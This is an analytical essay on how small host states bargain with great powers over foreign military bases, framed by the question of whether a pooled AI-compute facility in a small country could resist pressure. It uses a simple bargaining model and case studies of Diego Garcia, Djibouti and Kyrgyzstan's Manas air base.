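# Small states bargaining over foreign military base access

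## What a foreign base agreement trades

A foreign military base stands on one country's territory and serves another country's armed forces. The United States has the largest network of them, and since the Second World War it has obtained most of its basing rights by agreement with the host countries, many of them far smaller and poorer. Small hosts have charged rent, taken offers from rival powers, reopened signed deals and sometimes sent the foreign troops home. The larger powers have paid hosts, threatened them and outbid each other for access. These dealings bear on the general question of how easily great powers can buy or pressure a small state that has something they want.

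The question matters for *pooled compute*, proposals to put several countries' AI chips (the processors that train and run AI models) in one monitored facility in a small third country. Such a facility protects nobody if one great power can use money or threats to make the host hand over the chips or turn the inspectors away. Countries hosting foreign bases have faced similar offers and threats for about eighty years, so their record is a useful, if imperfect, guide.

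The *host state* is the country whose territory the base stands on, and the *user state* is the foreign power that operates from it. The host grants *access*, which *Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, 2016), a study of US bases for the US research organisation RAND, defines as permission to use another country's territory or airspace for military operations. In return, the host gets *compensation*, which covers rent, aid, loans, contracts, arms and protection.

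Pettyjohn and Kavanagh give three reasons the United States wants access to foreign bases: to stay close to allies and important regions, to fight far from home with aircraft of limited range, and to maintain communications stations and stopover points around the world. Navies also need access because a ship that has fired all its missiles must reload in a calm port. These uses depend on the host's location rather than its wealth or strength, so a poor country can have something a superpower badly wants.

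### The parts of an agreement

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Overseas Basing*, the United States usually acquires basing rights through bilateral executive agreements. A president can conclude these without a treaty vote in the Senate. Their form varies a lot, but the bargaining tends to cover territory, duration, payment, the legal status of the troops, permitted uses and termination. One example that deals with all of these in detail is the agreement Britain and Mauritius signed on 22 May 2025 over Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a joint British and American base, although it has not come into force.

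Britain separated Diego Garcia and the rest of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, and has held the islands since. Under the agreement, Mauritius gets sovereignty, while Britain buys the continued use of its base on Diego Garcia and a say over what happens nearby. The base territory is Diego Garcia and the 12 nautical miles of sea around it. On the other islands, Mauritius and Britain must jointly decide whether to admit a third country's security forces, except in emergencies, and Mauritius must hold a security review, with British input, before it approves any development.

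The *duration* of Britain's agreement with Mauritius is 99 years, with a possible extension of 40. If the two sides fail to agree on the extension, Britain has a right of first refusal for 40 years, so it can take the island on whatever terms Mauritius offers to anyone else. Other leases are much shorter. *Good Things Come in Small Packages*, from the Council of American Ambassadors, describes the 2014 US deal with Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa, as a 20-year lease with an option for ten more.

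The *payment* has several parts. The Library of Congress (2025) lists an annual sum to Mauritius, a £40 million trust fund for the Chagossians (the islanders whom Britain removed to make way for the base), and £45 million a year for 25 years for development projects in Mauritius.

Governments often sign a separate status of forces agreement to settle the *legal status of the troops*. The main issue is which country may put a foreign soldier on trial. *Status of Forces Agreement (SOFA)*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service guide, counts more than a hundred such US agreements, some a single page long and one, with Germany, over 200. In most, the two countries share jurisdiction. In some, such as the one with Mongolia, the United States keeps criminal jurisdiction over its own people, though Mongolia may ask it to waive that right. Jurisdiction can become a political issue when troops harm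 civilians. In 2002 a US armoured vehicle ran over and killed two girls in South Korea. Because the soldiers were on duty, the US military tried them, and it acquitted them. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh record widespread protests afterwards against the verdict and the American presence.

A status of forces agreement does not generally authorise any mission, so the permitted uses of a base have to be set separately. Mauritius has agreed to give Britain unrestricted control of armed operations on Diego Garcia. Britain need only inform Mauritius promptly after an attack on another country launched directly from the base. Saudi Arabia conceded much less in 2003, when it limited US forces at Prince Sultan Air Base to nonlethal operations during the invasion of Iraq.

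A base agreement also sets the terms of *termination*. Mauritius may end its agreement with Britain only if Britain fails to pay, if Britain attacks or threatens to attack it, or if an armed attack on Mauritius comes directly from the base. Britain can take the matter to arbitration. By contrast, the 2001 agreement that gave the United States use of the Karshi-Khanabad air base let the Uzbek government demand closure within 180 days, according to Cooley's 2005 article *Base Politics*. The Uzbek government invoked that clause in July 2005, soon after the United States had backed an airlift of Uzbek refugees whom Uzbekistan wanted returned.

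### What the host keeps

The host keeps sovereignty over the land in all of these deals. The Diego Garcia agreement first states that Mauritius is sovereign over the whole archipelago, and Mauritius then uses that authority to let Britain run the base. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh find the same structure in US agreements since 1945. The host limits its own authority for a time, but because it remains sovereign, it can reopen the terms. The early postwar agreements heavily favoured the United States, and hosts soon used that power to get better terms.

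In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that France meant to recover the full exercise of its sovereignty on its own territory, and the last US forces had left by April 1967. A small host has the same right to ask foreign troops to leave, but it takes a bigger risk than France, which was a nuclear power with a large economy.

Cooley and Nexon (2013), in *The Empire Will Compensate You*, argue that much of the American basing network resembles an empire, with a strong centre and unequal ties to each host. Yet the United States rarely rules its hosts, which leaves it open to bargaining failures that an imperial governor would not face. The exceptions include Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, the Panama Canal Zone and Okinawa before 1972, which Pettyjohn and Kavanagh list among the places where US basing did not rest on a voluntary arrangement.

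Sovereignty doesn't guarantee that the host will get what it signed for. The Diego Garcia agreement stalled because the British Parliament did not pass the necessary legislation. The Institute for Security Studies, in *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026), traces this to the United States, which withdrew its support amid quarrels with Britain over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to allow attacks on Iran from the island. The United States never signed the agreement, but on 23 September 2026 Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, acknowledged that it could not go ahead without American backing. By 17 November the Mauritian prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, had told the National Assembly that his government would not wait indefinitely and was considering every option in international law, as allAfrica reported in *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille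 juridique* (2026).

### Standing rights and single operations

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh think earlier writers had blurred the distinction between *peacetime access*, the standing right to keep forces or facilities in the host state, and *contingency access*, permission to use the territory for one particular operation. A state that grants the first can still refuse the second. In the Iran case, the Americans kept their base on Diego Garcia, but Britain, which controls the island, refused to allow offensive operations from it.

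Basing rights are separate from permission to use a country's airfields for a particular operation. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, every NATO ally except Portugal refused to let the United States resupply Israel from air bases on its soil, but US basing rights in Europe remained secure. In the Kosovo war of 1999, US aircraft flew from French and Hungarian airfields, although the United States had no bases in either country.

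A user state that ignores the distinction can lose both kinds of access. In 1975 President Gerald Ford sent troops from bases in Thailand to free the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a hijacked American merchant ship, although the Thai prime minister had expressly forbidden it. The US recovered the ship and crew, but the Thai public was furious, and Thailand then refused to renew US basing rights.

Rent pays for the runway, the barracks and the right to be there in peacetime, but the foreign military may still need the host's permission to use the base for combat. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that having a permanent base did not make hosts more likely to give that permission.

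### Why hosts agree

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh classify hosts by their main reason for letting foreign troops in. In a *transactional* relationship, the host grants access chiefly for compensation. Their example among current small hosts is Djibouti, which has housed US forces since 2002. In a *mutual defence* relationship, the host and the user state fear the same enemy, as South Korea and the United States do. An *enduring* partner is a host whose elites (officials, politicians, diplomats, policy experts) strongly support the relationship with the user state itself, so the base outlives its original purpose. They class Britain as a mutual defence partner up to 1990, when the Soviet Union was the common threat, and as an enduring partner from 1991, because US forces stayed after that threat had gone.

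No statistic shows why a government said yes, so Pettyjohn and Kavanagh sorted the relationships by reading the history of each and judging which motive came first. The enduring group is also somewhat circular. A country gets into it by keeping the bases after the original threat or payment has disappeared, so it is unsurprising that its members are reliable hosts.

The transactional group matters most for small states with something to sell. A host in this group has good reason to emphasize the harm the base does and the anger of its own public, because both strengthen its bargaining position at the next negotiation. It also tends to prefer short contracts, since it can ask for more each time one expires. Some of the public anger is real. People can see that the base serves the foreign power more than it serves them, and they may suspect, often correctly, that officials are pocketing the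 rent.

### What the host receives

Rent is the most visible form of compensation, but it is often a small part of the total. The United States paid Uzbekistan $15 million for the Karshi-Khanabad airfield. According to Cooley, as a tacit part of the same bargain, it also provided $120 million in military hardware and surveillance equipment for the army, $82 million for the security services and $55 million in export credits in 2002. These total $257 million, about 17 times the payment for the airfield.

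Other hosts have taken different forms of compensation. In 1953 Spain, under the dictator Francisco Franco, gave the United States air bases, naval stations and pipelines in exchange for $226 million in military and economic aid. Djibouti's 2014 deal doubled the annual lease payment to $63 million, and the Obama administration promised to seek a law giving Djiboutian companies preferential access to contracts at the base. Congress passed the law that December.

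Much of the payment is made outside the rent for political reasons. According to Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, the US government does not admit that it pays for basing rights and prefers to present its bases as common defence. It has therefore tended to pay through the aid budget. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *U.S. Base-Rights Payments after the Cold War* (1993) identifies the two main channels as Foreign Military Financing (military aid) and the Economic Support Fund (economic aid). Countries with base-rights arrangements received about 10% of US foreign assistance in an average year between 1962 and 1992.

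Some compensation never appears in a budget. In 1961 the United States backed a UN Security Council resolution calling for reform in Angola, then a Portuguese colony. Portugal's ruler, António de Oliveira Salazar, threatened to restrict American access to bases in the Azores, and Cooley writes that the White House had changed its position by early 1962. This change was probably worth more to Salazar than a higher rent.

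The real price of a base usually lies somewhere in the wide gap between the published rent and the total of everything the host receives. The United States also wanted Uzbek help against terrorism, so some of the $257 million might have gone to Uzbekistan without an airfield. Aid to an ally under threat may likewise have little to do with its bases. Export credits are loans, so counting their full value also overstates the price.

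### What "small" means

In this bargaining, a host counts as small if its income is low compared with that of the country using the base. The British government puts the average cost of the Diego Garcia agreement at £101 million a year. That is about 0.2% of Britain's defence budget, according to the Library of Congress, and less than the annual cost of running an aircraft carrier without its aircraft.

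Income from a base can be large relative to the host's economy. Cooley estimated in 2005 that fees and business from the US air base in Kyrgyzstan, a poor former Soviet republic, were worth 5 to 10% of the country's GDP. Because this estimate includes private firms' earnings and is a share of GDP rather than of government revenue, it doesn't show how much the Kyrgyz government would have lost if the Americans had left. Not every base brings in this much. Cooley expected the bases then being negotiated in Bulgaria and Romania, with at most 1,000 troops per country, to disappoint people there who hoped for an economic boom.

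Still, a gap like the Kyrgyz one changes how both sides bargain. A great power can double its offer with little effect on its budget, and so can its rival. A host that has built part of its economy around the base has to consider what happens if the money stops.

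## How the price of access is set

The price of a base depends on each side's *outside option*, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails. For the user state, this is usually the next best site. For the host, it may be an empty airfield or a rival power's money. A simple bargaining model with three quantities can show how these options affect the price and when a rival can pay to have a base closed.

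### The range without a rival

Let *v* be how much more the site is worth to the user state than its next best site, in millions of dollars a year. Suppose the site is worth 150 before the user pays the host, and the next best site would be worth 50 after the user pays that host. Then *v* is 100, and the user should leave if the host demands more than that.

Let *c* be the host's cost, the smallest payment that would leave it no worse off than having no base. In *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities?*, Blankenship, Preble and colleagues name retaliation by the user's adversaries and domestic opposition in the host state as two large parts of this cost. Neither has a market price, so *c* is partly a political judgment.

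Any price between the host's cost of granting access (*c*) and the value of that access to the foreign state (*v*) makes both sides better off than no deal. If *c* is higher than *v*, no such price exists. Even an offer that looks enormous can fail because it is below *c*. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the United States offered Turkey a $6 billion aid package for full military cooperation. According to Political Science Now's *The Politics of Overseas Military Bases*, tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the war, and the Turkish parliament then rejected any use of the country's air bases for attacks on Iraq. Turkey already hosted US forces, so its cost of cooperating in this war must have been far above its ordinary cost of hosting.

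If *v* = 100 and *c* = 10, the deal creates a gain of 90, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. A common assumption is that they split it equally. The mathematician John Nash derived this rule in 1950 from a few conditions on how rational people bargain. *Nash-Peering* (2016), a paper on pricing connections between internet networks, illustrates it with two people who must spend all their savings to recover a hidden treasure. Each should get back their savings plus half of what is left. By the same rule, the host gets back its cost of 10 plus half of the 90, so the price is 55 and the user gains 45.

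A more realistic model, in which the two sides take turns making offers, also leads to an equal split. The side making an offer needs to give the other only as much as it could get by refusing and making its own offer in the next round (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*). If waiting one round shrinks the gain by 1%, the side that goes first gets 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%, of the gain. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears.

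This assumes both sides are equally patient. If the host discounts the future at twice the user's rate, it gets only a third of the gain and the price falls to 40. If the user discounts at twice the host's rate, the price rises to 70. A government that can't pay next month's salaries is therefore in a weak position, and so is an air force that needs the runway for a war already under way.

Some hosts want the foreign troops there. South Korea resisted US withdrawals through the 1970s, and Poland has pushed for a permanent US base. For such a host, *c* can be negative. With *c* = −20, the equal split gives a price of 40 instead of 55, and the next step of the model implies that a rival would have to offer more than 120 to get the base closed. This fits Blankenship and colleagues' view that bases last longer in such countries than in transactional hosts.

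### When a rival pays for eviction

A rival power may offer the host a *payment for exclusion*, *x*, which is money or favours in return for keeping the user out. Russia's 2009 offer to Kyrgyzstan, which hosted a US air base at Manas, may have been such an offer. The host receives *x* only if the base closes, so keeping the base now costs it *c* + *x*. It needs a price of at least that much, and if that is more than *v*, it evicts the user.

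If the rival offers *x* = 95 to close the base, the host needs 105 from the user to keep it open, because it would forgo the 95 and bear hosting costs of 10. The site is worth only 100 to the user, so the host closes the base and takes the rival's offer. In this example, any offer above 90 is enough to close the base.

When *x* = 60, both sides would accept any price from 70 to 100, so the base can stay. Determining the exact price requires one more assumption, for which economists have two standard options.

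If the rival's offer is the host's fallback during talks, the host starts from 60 rather than zero. A deal with the user is worth 90 in total, 30 more than the host could get from the rival. The host ends up with 75 after costs (60 plus half of that 30), so the price is 85. In general, the price on this assumption is (*v* + *c* + *x*)/2, and every extra dollar from the rival raises it by 50 cents, however small the offer.

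*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) supplies the alternative assumption, the *outside option principle*. A rival's offer matters only if it beats what the host gets from the present deal. At a price of 55, the host gets 45 after costs. If the rival offers 40, the host would lose by accepting, so the user can ignore any threat to do so. If the rival offers 60, the threat is real, and the user has to raise its price to 70 so that the host gets 60 after costs. It need not go higher, because the host can then do no better by leaving.

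The two assumptions give quite different prices for small and medium offers, and they come together as the offer approaches the tipping point:

| Rival's offer (*x*) | Price if the offer is the fallback during talks | Price under the outside option principle |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 55 | 55 |
| 40 | 75 | 55 |
| 60 | 85 | 70 |
| 80 | 95 | 90 |
| 95 | Base closes | Base closes |

Which one fits depends on when the host would get the rival's money. Binmore and colleagues use the example of a strike in their 1989 survey, where the relevant fallback is what workers and employer receive during the strike. A host that has suspended access and is already receiving the rival's payments while it negotiates is in a similar position. Its fallback is 60, and the 85 is plausible. If the rival will pay only after all the foreign troops have left, the host gets nothing from it during the talks, and the outside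 option principle fits better.

A coup or a parliamentary vote could also end negotiations before either side wants, and the host would then take the rival's money. When fear of such a breakdown is the main reason to settle, the rival's offer again works as the fallback during talks. If the negotiators worry about both delay and breakdown, the price in the example lies between 70 and 85.

I don't think much weight should rest on the exact figures.

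Binmore and colleagues warn that small changes in the negotiating rules can change the result. In their main version, a party can walk out only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to save the deal. If a party can instead walk out as soon as the other side refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final. The model then has several possible outcomes, and the other side believes the ultimatum in only some of them. Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, examines how well the outside option principle holds under such changes.

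### Offers the host doubts

If the host expects to receive only half of a rival's promised 60, the offer is worth 30 to it. The price is then 70 if the offer is the host's fallback during talks. Under the outside option principle, the price stays at 55 because 30 is less than the 45 the host already gets. Doubt about payment can also keep a base open. The host would close the base for a certain 95, but if it expects to receive only half, the offer is worth 47.5 and the user can keep the base for as little as 57.5.

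A rival that wants the base closed has good reason to pay the host some of the money early. This protects the host if the rival breaks its promise, but the host could take the advance and keep the base anyway.

The user may also doubt that the offer exists. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* is the title of *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022)

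A study of negotiators who cannot check each other's alternatives covers cases like this one, where every dollar one side gives up goes to the other. If the negotiation always reaches an efficient outcome, the gains each side can expect cannot depend on the private value of its outside option. Intuitively, if claiming an outside offer of 60 raised the price, a host with an offer of 20 would claim 60 too. The state seeking access could catch the bluff only by sometimes refusing to pay, and some of those refusals would destroy deals that both sides wanted.

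A host gains more from a rival offer it can prove, such as a signed loan agreement, than from hints about interest elsewhere. A user state that claims it could easily move to another country also gains more if it can prove that claim.

The model has so far treated *x* as fixed, but a rival can raise its bid. Binmore and colleagues discuss a seller with one indivisible good and two buyers who value it differently. In the standard cooperative solution, the buyer with the higher valuation gets the good, at a price no lower than the other buyer's valuation. The decision to keep or close a base is similarly indivisible. If the rival would pay up to 80 for closure and hosting costs the host 10, the host can hope to push the user's price to at least 90.

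A rival that expects to lose may still want to bid. It pays only if the base closes, so an offer the user will certainly match costs the rival nothing and makes its adversary's base more expensive. But if the rival has misjudged *v*, it will have to pay for an eviction it didn't want at that price, or break its promise to the host.

### A rival that wants its own base

If a second foreign power wants a base but doesn't demand that the first user leave, the host can collect rent from both, as Djibouti does. Suppose the second power's base brings the host 20 a year after costs. The host gets that 20 whether or not it reaches a deal with the first user, so the money doesn't make it more willing to walk away. The first user's price stays at 55, and the host is 20 better off.

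A host offered 60 to evict a foreign power must choose between that power and the one paying for its exclusion, but it can accept a rent of 60 for a second base without evicting anyone. Several great powers can therefore bid for space in the same country without threatening one another's access.

The separation no longer holds if the first user objects to its new neighbour. For example, Chinese forces near an American base might watch its aircraft and ships. If this reduces the site's value to the first user from 100 to 80, the equal split reduces the price from 55 to 45. More rivals can therefore lower the price of each base, even if the host's total income rises.

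The first user might instead pay the host to keep the second power out. Suppose exclusion is worth 30 to the first user and would cost the host 20 in lost rent. If they split the difference equally, the price of exclusion is 25, and the total price rises from 55 to 80. If exclusion were worth only 15 to the first user, it would not pay enough to cover the host's loss, and both bases would stay.

### Evidence from US bases in Africa

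In their 2024 article *The Market for Foreign Bases*, the political scientists Renanah Miles Joyce and Brian Blankenship examined how competition affects the cost of bases. Researchers had commonly believed that a user pays more when it has rivals, but had done little to establish why. Joyce and Blankenship distinguish three mechanisms, which they call denial, crowding out and information.

*Denial* is the user's effort to limit its rivals' access. A user may pay for denial as well as for its own access, as in the example where excluding rivals raises the price from 55 to 80.

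*Crowding out* means that a rival's economic incentives make the user's own less effective, which can happen even when the rival attaches no conditions about the user's base. A government short of money may accept a lot of political trouble for another $10 million, but may refuse once the rival has provided plenty of loans and investment. If each extra dollar becomes half as valuable to the host, the smallest payment that makes hosting worthwhile doubles from 10 to 20, and the equal-split price rises from 55 to 60.

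*Information* is what the host knows about the value of its site. A host that believes *v* is 50 might settle for 30. When other powers start asking for land, it may realise that *v* is closer to 100 and ask for 55 next time, even though the user's needs haven't changed.

Joyce and Blankenship combined new data on US compensation and bases in Africa with a case study of the US presence in Djibouti. They found that Chinese economic incentives had made American ones less effective at securing access. In Djibouti, leaders demanded more US compensation as other countries sought bases there. Joyce and Blankenship attribute this to American efforts to limit rivals' access, which supports the denial mechanism, and to Djibouti's learning about the value of its location, which supports the information mechanism.

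The crowding-out result concerns how well US money secures access. It doesn't give a going rate for a base or show whether the model's price of 70 or 85 is more realistic. The result is also hard to interpret as cause and effect, because China and the United States don't distribute money at random. Both may spend more in countries with valuable ports. The United States may also increase aid where it already fears losing access, which would make the aid look ineffective even if it helped.

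The money is hard to measure because the totals depend on which kinds of finance are counted. *Djibouti's First, But Will it Last?* (Miles and Blankenship 2016) counts $10 million in Chinese development assistance to Djibouti between 2010 and 2013, and more than $45 million from the United States. Including other official finance, much of which serves commercial aims, adds $134 million to the Chinese figure and nothing to the American one. China looks like a minor donor when only development assistance is counted, and a much larger one than the United States when other official finance is included.

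Defence contracts also make it difficult to tell how much the US pays for access. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Joyce and Blankenship put "strategic" US defence spending overseas, usually contracts with limited competition, at more than $1 billion a year. Some of it buys military access, but some pays for rebuilding states after wars. The lack of transparency about the US presence overseas, which the two discussed in a Cato Institute podcast, makes it harder to match payments to bases.

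Data on existing bases leave out the deals that failed because the host's minimum was above the user's maximum. *Military Basing Abroad* (2011), a doctoral thesis, approaches this problem by examining which countries get US bases at all. It derives predictions from a formal bargaining model and tests them on US deployments from 1898 to 2004. Autocracies, distant states, US allies, powerful states and countries at war were more likely to be hosts. Because this list includes powerful states and allies, results from African hosts may not apply to bases in general.

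The African result may also partly reflect the period studied. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese lending to Africa has declined over the past decade as China has moved towards smaller, lower-risk projects, although Chinese direct investment and contracting have grown. If loans caused most of the crowding out, American money may now have more effect than it did at the height of Chinese lending, but the crowding out could persist if investment and trade were the main cause.

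Evidence from Djibouti suggests that a rival can affect the price of access even if it doesn't demand the first tenant's eviction. When a second tenant arrives, the host can learn what to charge, and the first tenant may pay for limits on the second. In the simplest version of the model, however, a second tenant doesn't affect the first tenant's price.

### How other sites weaken a host

A user state with a good alternative has less reason to pay. In the example, the site was worth 150 and the next best site 50. Suppose the user finds another country where a base would be worth 110 after rent. The first site is still worth 150, but the host loses most of its bargaining power because *v* falls from 100 to 40. The equal-split price falls from 55 to 25.

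According to Miles and Blankenship, the United States can credibly threaten to relocate in regions where several states sell access. They see the reverse in Djibouti, where several powers are trying to buy access from one seller. Borowicz, in *Port in the Desert*, likewise describes Djibouti as one of the few places in its region that could host a US base. Its position near the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, is hard to replace with a cheaper airfield a thousand miles away.

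The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Rebalancing U.S. Forces* (2017) describes a network of small sites in the Asia-Pacific that the United States could expand in a crisis, or abandon if a host's domestic politics made them not worth keeping. These options would limit any one host's leverage over American policymakers. In *Access Denied?*, Joyce and Blankenship (2021) also recommend that the United States arrange spare sites well before a crisis. They cite the war in Afghanistan, when Pakistan closed supply routes through its territory and the United States belatedly had to set up a northern route.

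Good alternatives protect a user from being overcharged, but they also make it easier for a rival bidder to get the user evicted. With *v* at 100, the rival had to offer more than 90 to close the base. With *v* at 40, anything over 30 is enough, because the user would rather move than match it. Miles and Blankenship recount that the United States moved its operations to Romania in 2014 after losing the contest with Russia over Manas.

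A host can gain only so much by encouraging a bidding war. If the state using the base leaves, its rival no longer has to outbid anyone, and the next offer may be much lower. A host that wants a high income for many years needs the current user to stay interested and the rival to keep believing that the user might return.

Spare sites cost money, and Joyce and Blankenship note that dispersed bases would put more strain on America's already overstretched air and missile defences. An undeveloped site also does little to lower the price of access, since the user would have to build a base there before it could move. Sunk investment helps the host for the same reason. The user can't take its runways and barracks with it, so it would pay more to stay to avoid the cost of building new ones.

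## A rival pays for eviction at Manas in Kyrgyzstan

Kyrgyzstan, then a country of about five million people, hosted the American air base at Manas from December 2001 to June 2014. In February 2009 Russia announced more than $2 billion in loans, grants and debt relief for the country. On the same day the Kyrgyz president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, said he would close the base. By June his government had agreed to let the Americans stay, at more than three times the old rent.

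Leaked cables from the US embassy in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, record much of the bargaining. They are good evidence of what Kyrgyz officials told the Americans, but those officials wanted more money and so had reason to exaggerate what others were offering.

### From $2 million to $17.4 million

The base occupied part of Manas International Airport, the main civilian airport near Bishkek. Tanker aircraft flew from it to refuel planes over Afghanistan, and most coalition troops passed through it on their way to or from the war. *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* (Nichol, 2009) reports 3,294 refuelling missions in 2008, about a fifth of all those flown over Afghanistan, and more than 170,000 troops in transit.

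The United States at first paid $2 million a year in rent for its base at Manas. The airport company also collected $7,000 for every take-off and landing, according to *US Transit Center at Manas*, NATO StratCom COE's case study of Russian economic pressure.

Far more money went on fuel. *Mystery at Manas* (2010), a report by the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs, found that by late 2010 the Pentagon had paid its contractors over $1.5 billion for jet fuel at the base. In the early years the contractors had to work through two local companies that controlled fuel handling at the airport. The son of Askar Akayev, then president, controlled one, and Akayev's son-in-law controlled the other. The two companies received $87 million and $32 million for fuel deliveries. Those sums are revenue rather than profit, but together they equal about sixty years of the original rent.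 The president's family therefore had a strong interest in the base, whatever rent the state charged.

Protesters forced Akayev from office in March 2005, and Bakiyev replaced him. That summer Uzbekistan evicted the Americans from Karshi-Khanabad, and some of that base's work moved to Manas. The United States now had fewer alternatives, and Bakiyev told it to raise the rent to $200 million a year or leave. The talks lasted until July 2006, when the two sides settled on $17.4 million.

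### What the $150 million was

The $150 million announced in the 2006 settlement confused people for years because rent was only part of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Asia* (2006), the two governments' joint statement described the sum as "total assistance and compensation over the next year". They gave no separate figure for rent. A week later, a Kyrgyz official said in RFE/RL's *U.S. To Stay In Kyrgyz Military Base* (2006) that the rent was $20 million and was part of the larger package. American officials put the rent at $17.4 million.

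Bakiyev treated the whole $150 million as payment for the base. In June 2007 he complained to Richard Boucher, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, that Kyrgyzstan had received "only $7 million" that year. Boucher replied that the $150 million covered all US payments and assistance to Kyrgyzstan, and that the United States had made every base payment on time. The U.S. Embassy in Bishkek's cable on the meeting, *Bakiyev Tells Boucher Base Is Bilateral Issue* (2007), ends with the comment that Bakiyev was either poorly briefed or choosing to misunderstand. His government also resented that the United States counted programmes such as the Peace Corps towards the total. By July 2007 it was proposing changes to the year-old deal, according to the U.S. Embassy in Bishkek's *Kyrgyz NSC Deputy on Base-Related Issues* (2007).

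Nichol's figures for the US financial year 2008 separate the different kinds of money:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Lease of the base | 17.4 |
| Airport operations and other land fees | 22.5 |
| Air traffic control upgrades | 0.5 |
| Local contracts and charity | about 24 |
| US foreign aid to Kyrgyzstan | 32.6 |
| Total | about 96 |

The rent was therefore $17.4 million, or about $40 million counting the airport and land fees. The base brought about $64 million into the Kyrgyz economy, although some of that paid for goods and services the Americans received. Adding foreign aid, which Kyrgyzstan might have received without a base, gives the $96 million.

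Eurasianet's *Kyrgyzstan* reported that in January 2009 General David Petraeus, the US commander for the region, put total aid at about $150 million a year, of which about $63 million was connected to Manas. The Washington Times (2009) then wrote that the United States was paying about $150 million a year for access to the base, which is more than eight times the lease.

### Russia's offer

Russia had accepted the American base after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2003 it opened its own small air base nearby at Kant. It grew less tolerant as the Americans stayed. According to Nichol, the campaign against the base intensified in the months after the 2006 rent deal, when Russian and pro-Russian media claimed that it polluted the area and endangered civilians. They could point to real incidents. In December 2006 an American serviceman shot dead a Kyrgyz truck driver, Alexander Ivanov,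 at a checkpoint, and the United States later moved the serviceman out of the country. It paid Ivanov's widow twenty times her husband's annual salary, but the case still angered many people.

In August 2007 Vladimir Putin, then Russia's president, offered to invest up to $2 billion in Kyrgyzstan if the two governments could find good projects. The global financial crisis then hit the Kyrgyz economy, and by late 2008 the talks included a loan to support the state budget. The package that Russia announced on 3 February 2009 had four parts:

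| Part | $ million | Terms |
|---|---:|---|
| Grant | 150 | No repayment |
| Budget loan | 300 | 0.75% interest over 40 years, with repayments starting after 10 |
| Kambarata-1 hydroelectric dam | 1,700 | Credit for a joint Russian-Kyrgyz company |
| Debt relief | 180 | In exchange for some Kyrgyz properties |
| Total | 2,330 | |

The total was about twice Kyrgyzstan's annual state budget of roughly $1.1 billion, but it overstates what Russia was giving away. Nearly three-quarters of it was credit for the dam, and Jamestown Foundation's *Bakiyev Pleases Moscow, Seeks to Oust U.S. Military Base* describes that credit as part of the investment Putin had promised in 2007. The credit was due to arrive between 2009 and 2013 and would have been worth little to Kyrgyzstan until the dam produced electricity.

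The grant and the budget loan came to $450 million, about 40% of a year's budget, but the loan had to be repaid. Discounted at 5% a year, the repayments were worth about $125 million when the loan was announced, which left a gift element of about $175 million. Together with the grant, that makes $325 million, plus whatever the debt relief was worth net of the properties Kyrgyzstan handed over. Even without the debt relief, this equals almost nineteen years of the American lease at $17.4 million a year.

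The offer may also have come with a threat. About 500,000 Kyrgyz worked in Russia and sent home around $1 billion a year. According to the U.S. Embassy in Bishkek's *Kyrgyz Demand Over $2 Billion to Keep Manas Open* (2009), Daniyar Usenov, Bakiyev's chief of staff, told the American ambassador on 2 February that Putin, by then prime minister, had threatened to expel these workers unless the base closed. If Usenov was telling the truth, closing the base would have protected an annual income more than twice the grant and budget loan combined.

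Usenov is an unreliable witness. He told the ambassador that Russia would forgive $283 million of debt, about $100 million more than Russia announced the next day. He also described a Chinese offer of $3 billion in credits and investment, also conditional on closing the base, which the embassy had not heard of before.

### The closure order and the reversal

At the same meeting, Usenov told the ambassador that to keep the base, the United States would have to pay $300 million a year, get other creditors to forgive $1.8 billion of Kyrgyz debt, put $2 billion into a joint energy venture and lend $500 million on the same easy terms as the Russian loan. He also asked for $150 million "owed" from 2006. He called the base a "marketable good" and finished with "Show me the money." He added that Bakiyev would probably announce the closure in Moscow, but that the Americans should take this as a signal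 to start negotiating.

Bakiyev announced the closure the next day, at a press conference with Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev. He blamed inadequate American payments and public opposition, and said that counter-terrorism operations in Afghanistan had ended. Parliament voted overwhelmingly for closure on 19 February, and Bakiyev signed the law on 20 February. The Americans then had 180 days to leave under the original agreement. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, said Manas was important but "not irreplaceable", and that he would consider a somewhat larger payment but not a ridiculous one.

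On 18 March the Kyrgyz foreign minister, Kadyrbek Sarbayev, agreed to receive an American negotiating team on 2 April and not to publicise its visit, according to a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Bishkek (2009). On 2 April Bakiyev also signed a law cancelling the access of eleven other countries whose forces had used Manas, so to the public the government would have appeared to be completing the base's closure.

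The U.S. Embassy in Bishkek's *Kyrgyz Foreign Minister Says Transit Center Agreements Are Fine* (2009) records that by 15 April Sarbayev had told the ambassador the draft agreements were acceptable in principle. Russia was still paying, and Kimer (2009) reported in *Bribing Kyrgyzstan*, a blog post of 30 April, that Moscow had delivered $450 million, the size of the grant and budget loan together. The Americans and the Kyrgyz had by then been talking for four weeks, though Kimer thought the payment had made an American return to negotiations unlikely. They concluded their agreement in May, according to the embassy's page *Transit Center at Manas*.

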